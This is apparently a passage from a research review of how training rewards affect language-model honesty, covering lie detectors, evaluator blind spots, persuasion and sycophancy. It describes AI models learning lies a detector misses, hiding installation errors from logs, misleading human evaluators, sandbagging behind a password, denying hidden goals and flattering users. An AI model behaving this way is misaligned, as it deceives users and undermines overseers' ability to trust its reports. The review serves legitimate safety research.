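When training doesn't reward a model for admitting failure, how often it does so can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, and was then rewarded only for correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, it solved between 34% and 49% of problems, but admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. The admission rate ended above its starting level in ten runs and below it in the other ten, so the reward did not consistently teach the model to conceal failures.

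When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the tiny differences in rounding were enough to make the admission rate range from 19% to 85%. Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", also varied widely, from none to 90% of answers, when nothing determined when it should appear. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

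A reward for the answer can also discourage admissions directly. In a GRPO group with both successes and failures, a failed answer scores below average, and the update makes the whole answer less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. Feng and colleagues exempted that sentence from the penalty in three pairs of runs, which raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. Their later experiments did not show that the exemption makes admissions more consistent between runs. Confessions already have this protection because they receive their own score, but Feng and colleagues did not test them.

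### Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques

Developers can also train honesty by imitation. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators, compares many techniques in five tests, each using a Claude model that tells falsehoods in a particular situation.

| Test | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
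| Harm Pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user's purpose seems harmful |
| MASK, an honesty benchmark | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | States falsehoods that suit an assigned role |
| Password Lock | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies it |
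| Auditing game | Claude Haiku 3.5 with extra training | Pursues a hidden goal of pleasing reward models and denies it |

The main evidence that these models know better is that they answer correctly when the pressure to lie is gone. This evidence is weaker in some tests than in others. In a simulated follow-up to Password Lock, 77% of the model's wrong solutions were called wrong, but so were 40% of its correct ones.

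Wang and colleagues did not let any technique use labelled examples from the tests, because honesty matters most where nobody has the labels. The best technique was further training on unrelated examples of honesty. In one of these, an assistant is told to play down car faults and tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal. When the driver asks if that was honest, the assistant admits that it was not. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%.

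The gains varied widely. The best combination reached about 80% or more on three of the tests. In the auditing game, honesty training alone reached 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. Training on ordinary text or code helped much less than training on honest examples, so the gains did not come simply from the models losing their ability to lie.

More elaborate methods did worse. Wang and colleagues tried adding a "direction" for honesty to the model's activations, adding random noise to them, and training a separate "honest-only" persona. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it also made the ordinary assistant more honest, so the two were not really separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates them by putting the honest persona in an add-on that is switched off while the main model answers. This protects the main model from side effects, but it also means the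 training cannot make the main model's answers more honest.

Lie detection proved harder to improve than honesty. Asking each model whether a quoted transcript contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82 (chance is 0.5). Asking a version trained for honesty raised the average to 0.88. Wang and colleagues suggest that an honest version of a model might one day help grade the original during training, but they did not test whether it would stay honest when used this way.

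### Lie detectors in the training process

A model's activations sometimes hold information that its answers don't. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a probe could still separate true cases from false ones in models that had learned to bluff. A reward based on activations might therefore detect bluffing that a reward based on behaviour cannot. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one contradicted by information the model had been given.

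The researchers trained a probe on a small set of labelled pairs and used it to help label the rest. Cheap evaluators prefer a lie if they don't notice it, so answers that the probe flags go to expert evaluators. In the simulation, a lie that the probe missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a lie that it caught −1. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences, then used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs without sampling new answers.

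| Training method | Lies the detector caught when labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

If the detector catches a random share c of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c points on average, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if c is below a third. A model that could not predict which lies would pass should therefore have become honest with a detector that caught 57% of them. Instead, the model learned to produce the kinds of lies that the detector missed. GRPO makes this possible because the model tries many answers and learns which ones score well, whereas DPO gives it little chance to experiment.

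The penalty for moving away from the starting model also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies about 90% of the time, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector at least that good, a strong penalty, and a second detector, not used in training, to check the result. These measures don't remove the incentive to lie, because a lie that gets past the detector still receives the highest reward.

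*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models told fewer undetected lies after training. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected lies was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning began. Rejecting every suspicious answer worked about as well as sending it to an expert, and cost less.

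However, the detector's training examples have to resemble the text it will judge. When it was trained on other models' writing, it flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at the strictest settings. If training rejects every flagged answer, it penalizes honesty in these cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the detector only for labelling, because other researchers had found that using one directly as a penalty can teach models to evade it. A strong enough limit on how far the model changes during training prevents this.

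### Activations as a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes directly in the reward. One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When a claim looks doubtful, the program prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction succeeded, and this estimate supplies most of the reward. The cost was about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a stronger model check everything with web searches.

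With training, monitoring and inserted corrections combined, Google's Gemma 3 12B made 58% fewer false claims. Training alone reduced them by 10%. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of its answer more careful, which added 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves added 13. The untrained model with the same monitoring and corrections made roughly 31% fewer false claims. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not improve by saying less.

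To make evasion harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its score only through what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. They found no sign of evasion but say it might appear with more training.

They describe the probes as reading the model's beliefs, but the probes learned from another model's judgments about which claims were false. The reward is therefore closer to a quick estimate of accuracy than to a reward for sincerity. If the original model firmly believed something false, a perfect probe for belief, unlike a perfect probe for accuracy, would reward the model for asserting it.

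### How well detectors read belief

A reward for sincerity needs a detector that responds to lying itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. On models instructed to lie, the detectors worked better the more capable the model was. The researchers then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when translating into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked.

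On these models, the balanced accuracy of the three detectors that use activations or word probabilities fell from a range of 0.81 to 0.85 to a range of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the model's written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours the judge because Cooney and colleagues chose models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

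This is a serious problem for rewards, because training against a detector may itself produce models that have learned to lie. A detector that catches 95% of the lies a model is instructed to tell may catch a smaller share of the lies that survive training.

Testing a better detector is difficult for the related reason that researchers must establish what a model believes by some other means before they can show that it is lying. The tests can therefore include only lies that another method already reveals. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed.

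## Rewards for answers that evaluators accept

For most requests, developers have no answer key and no detector they trust to read a model's beliefs, so they reward answers that an evaluator accepts. The evaluator, a person or another model, has limited time and evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that raters' biases are likely to affect the reward model too.

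When evaluators notice an error, training can teach the model either to give the right answer or to make the error harder to notice. Both earn the same reward. If the model isn't capable of giving the right answer, it can only learn to make the error harder to notice.

Suppose that evaluators catch 80 of every 100 false answers. Training turns 40 of those 80 into right answers and the other 40 into errors that evaluators miss. Evaluators now approve all 100 answers, up from 20, but only 40 are right. They miss all 60 remaining errors even though they are as careful as before.

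### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one of its examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

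The table gives illustrative numbers for this example. The evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that a silent log hides a failure, so it values such a log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2.

| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | A success message | 10 | 10 |
| It failed, with errors shown | An error message | −5 | −5 |
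| It failed, with errors hidden | Nothing | −8 | −2 |
| The assistant skipped it | Nothing | 0 | −2 |

If half of all attempts work, an assistant that shows its errors has an average true value of 2.5, and the evaluator rates it at 2.5 too. An assistant that hides its errors has an average true value of 1, but the evaluator rates it at 4. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, and would do so as long as the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log stayed below 62.5%. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", raising the evaluator's overestimate in a way that also raises the reward.

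An evaluator that is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant turns on a detailed log that the user would rather not have. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, training favours turning on the log. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

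They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF prefers a worse way of behaving to the best one, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. How good a way of behaving looks equals how good it is, plus the evaluator's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. So if a worse way of behaving looks better than the best one, the evaluator must, on average, overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

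One remedy is to account for what the evaluator can't see in the formula that turns choices into scores. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. The method requires developers to know what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log, and they seldom do. Even with that knowledge, no amount of feedback can reveal some of the evaluator's preferences. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the evaluator's feedback can't show which of the two they would prefer. Developers can also give evaluators more information or help them judge, such as by having two models debate.

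### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training leads models to mislead real people. They separated three things that developers often treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the score that training uses to predict that approval.

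In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote Python programs and was rewarded if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between the reward and a person's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

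The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each argument and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
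|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

Before training, the question-answering model often undermined its own arguments, for instance by defending one answer and then switching to the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same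 problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator rejected it because the code was readable enough to see the mistake.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which made the answers more accurate and misled people far less. This suggests that the reward caused the misleading answers.

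### How realistic was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. So the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not determine whether its answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

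They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model but the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the complete stories accounted for most of the gain.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of withholding text from the judge, since people often can't read everything they assess, but a weaker defence of withholding it from the model, because a developer who wants right answers would normally supply the text that contains them.

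The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, who had been misled even though they had the full stories. The experiment therefore still shows that a judge who cannot check answers can train a model to mislead people who can, but it is no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model could have found the right answer. The programming result is less affected. The program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has rerun that experiment without these limits.

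Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but their rerun suggests that the strength of this incentive depends on what other ways the model has to win approval. The right answer may be the easiest one to defend if the model can find the truth and the judge can recognise it.

### The preference for confident wording

Evaluators who can't check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence that people approve assertive answers even when they are flawed. Most of the later evidence comes from reward models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes a finding that reward models score plain statements highest, statements with phrases such as "I'm certain" lower, and hedged statements lowest.

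A slight preference among raters can have a large effect in training. Suppose that raters who can't check the facts choose "It has 8K" over "It probably has 8K" 60% of the time. Under the formula that links choices to scores, a reward model that fits these choices scores the unhedged version higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. It always scores that version higher, although raters chose the hedged one 40% of the time. The update therefore favours the unhedged version in every GRPO group that contains both.

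In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured bias against hedged answers in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics and general knowledge. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

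To correct this, Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations on hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They averaged the differences to get a "direction" for hedging, then removed it from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%. The corrected models still scored plain answers higher on questions where they had picked the right answer without hedges, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong.

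A related correction for stated confidence was less reliable. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had identified the right answer. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose preference for confidence had been informative. They did not train an assistant with the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether it would hedge more appropriately.

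Correcting a bias in a reward model can also overcorrect or introduce other problems. Raters tend to choose longer answers, and developers have trained newer reward models not to share this preference. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models penalise length so heavily that they score a short wrong answer above a long right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias can redirect training towards another, because reward models typically rely on several superficial features that are correlated with one another and with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces such biases to patterns in the preference data. The method that worked for hedging did not work for sycophancy, because removing a reward model's preference for agreeing with users who are wrong also made it agree less with users who are right.

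### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, so developers can inspect their reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that models often choose the same answer as human experts for quite different reasons.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Experts preferred the second of two answers because the first broke the limit, used hashtags and never named the product. They also noted that the second left out part of the requested message. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer, but because it had emojis, clear labels and a heading that said "Under 100 Characters". It never checked whether the heading was true, so an assistant trained against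 such a judge could be rewarded for writing the heading while ignoring the limit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measure this with "rationale consistency", as follows.

1. A language model splits the experts' written explanation into separate, specific reasons and drops vague ones.
2. The reward model lists its own five most important reasons, then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model matches the two lists. Each reason can match at most one on the other list, so a single broad remark can't count several times.
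4. The score is the share of the experts' reasons that the reward model found, averaged over many examples, with partial credit for partial matches.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Relying on shortcuts is enough to explain it, and nothing in their evidence suggests pretence.

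Shortcuts work well in preference judgments because there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guessed at random would be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models frequently pair a correct preference with a flawed critique. The same models almost never reached a right answer in mathematics by invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

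Rewarding a model only for its verdict makes its reasons worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model this way, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

They then multiplied the reward for the verdict (1 or 0) by a reward for the reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match the expert reasons come early in the list. For each match, the program calculates the share of reasons up to that point that match. It then adds up these shares and divides the total by the number of expert reasons. With four expert reasons, matches in first and third place give a reward of (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place give only 0.16. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. Without that condition, the model learned to give verdicts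 that contradicted its own reasons.

The combined reward raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. Verdicts also improved. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. An assistant trained against the improved reward model scored 69.1% on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0%. It gained about two points on a set of hard prompts, which was within the margin of error.

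These tests did not measure whether the assistant's assertions became more accurate. Matching experts' reasons still means agreeing with evaluators, and would reproduce any mistake the experts shared. It helps that specific reasons refer to things anyone can check, such as a character count. The method also needs experts to write down their reasons, which makes it expensive to expand. On creative writing judged by different people, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, though training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.17.

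### Rewards for persuasion

Some rewards depend on whether an answer changes a person's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied such rewards in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A model with web search rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims made in these conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

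To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This method favors replies with high reward without changing the chatbot's parameters. The researchers also tried training the chatbot further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effects on open Llama models.

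| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

The persuasion reward reduced accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published what changed in training, so this comparison doesn't show that a reward for persuasion or approval caused the drop.

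False claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims in a conversation, and each extra claim added about 0.3 points. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims were not associated with extra persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

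Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

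If falsehoods add nothing to persuasion, a developer could penalise them without making the chatbot much less persuasive. The researchers did not test a reward that combined persuasion with such a penalty. The model would still argue for a position chosen in advance, and could do so by selecting true claims that favour it.

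## Rewards for answers that users like

Developers also collect ratings from the people who use an assistant, through thumbs-up buttons or votes between two answers. Unlike a hired evaluator, a user usually wants a particular answer. A customer who asks whether a cheap television has 8K may hope or already believe that it does, or may have bought it yesterday and want reassurance. "Yes, it has 8K" pleases all these customers, whether or not it is true. When a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy, researchers call this sycophancy.

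### Five assistants and a preference dataset

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented the problem in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. If the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work, even though they could name the real author when asked. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. When users objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

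To test whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

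The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on this data, showed the same mixture. When Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 misconceptions, it scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a simple correction 95% of the time. This comparison was uneven, because the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no details. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

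In another test, the reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, its pick was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have picked a sycophantic answer only 25% of the time, so for about half of these misconceptions the reward model picked a sycophantic answer over a truthful one.

Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced some forms of sycophancy. Human feedback seemed to contribute to sycophancy, but it was unclear when a reward would increase or reduce it.

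### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition mathematically. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and let the odds of agreement be the chance that the model agrees divided by the chance that it does not. Under an idealised form of training with a KL penalty, their result implies that

odds after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀.

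Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over answers that agree, and m₀ is the same average over answers that do not. An answer's reward is r, and β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, that answer scores about 0.4 higher than the other, as in the earlier example of hedged answers. With β = 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 7.6, so a model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would now agree 65% of the time. A model that never agreed with it would not change, because there would be no agreeing answers to reinforce.

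Whether weak training increases sycophancy depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average is then about −0.28, so the reward favours correction. Under strong training the highest scores matter most, so a few sycophantic answers with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

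Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When they sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, but a developer who looked only at the overall average would miss the questions on which they scored agreement higher.

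The same mathematics gives a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such answers is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or about 0.4 in the example. Applying the penalty requires some way of knowing which beliefs are false and a detector that recognises agreement, even when it is implicit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

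They also conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as with a thumbs-up button, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

### When people prefer agreement

Agreement is often correct, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account when they examined three datasets at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model label the user's claims with categories such as valid, invalid or contested, and score how much each answer agreed. The "gap" in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

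| Dataset | Who chose between answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. The gap between the two answers was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. A model could still learn from such data that agreement is generally good, and then agree with users who are wrong.

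The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. Its preference for agreement was strongest on invalid claims about morals and relationships, and its overall gap rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions but doesn't establish it, because the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on the data.

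The researchers trained a small Llama model with AI judges. They picked 20 values that might lead a judge to favour sycophancy and had Claude write marking instructions for each. Although the request to Claude did not mention sycophancy, the instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, models trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models whose instructions favoured the opposite of each value. The largest difference, six points, was for "supportiveness". The effect is modest, given that the researchers selected the values to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

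### Before any reward

Some sycophancy is present before training with rewards begins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions that sometimes began with a claim such as "I think the answer is B." Every pretrained model already shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

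In a second test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or another answer. Pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every version with later training gave them up more often. When the user also named an alternative, most of those versions abandoned answers they had been sure of about as readily as answers they had been unsure of. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models were complying with the objection rather than treating it as evidence.

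Some of the later versions had only been trained to imitate sample answers, with no training on preferences. A model can therefore learn to give way to objections without being rewarded for pleasing users. A reward can strengthen the habit or fail to remove it, and a developer who fixes the reward may still have to deal with what the model learned from text.

### A shop that pays for satisfaction

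The simulated shop with the televisions allows a more direct test, because the experimenters know what the assistant knows. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, as rated by simulated customers. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios: one where the cheapest product had the feature that the customer wanted, one where it lacked the feature, and one where its product sheet did not specify. They chose the cheapest product because getting the wanted feature at the lowest price is the best news for a customer, and therefore tempting to announce.

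The table shows what Llama 3 8B told customers about the feature, before and after RLHF.

| What the sheet showed | Claimed it was present | Expressed uncertainty | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

After training, the model said "yes" to nearly everyone. This made it slightly more accurate about products that had the feature, but it also made a "yes" much less informative. If the three situations are equally common, the sheet listed the feature in 73% of the cases where the model said "yes" before training, and in 39% of them afterwards. False claims rose most when the sheet was blank.

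Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that its claims had become less closely tied to those beliefs, a gap they measure with a "Bullshit Index". This suggests that the model was not simply confused, and that the reward reduced its sincerity as well as its accuracy.

Customers gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's replies, a 48% increase. They also received more empty praise, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. To estimate the harm, the researchers compared how well purchases turned out with and without each kind of statement. Before training, unsupported claims and paltering were about equally harmful. After training, the harm from unsupported claims had barely changed, but the harm from paltering had nearly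 doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making paltering the most harmful of the four. A penalty for false claims would not prevent this harm, because paltering uses only true statements.

The conflict is unusually stark in the shop because the training aimed only at satisfaction, customers gave their ratings before they could discover the truth (unlike in the hindsight version of the same shop), and the models were small. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the same training increased each kind of misleading statement by only 8% to 10%.

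### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a reward based on user satisfaction went wrong in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

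OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included new ways of using memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

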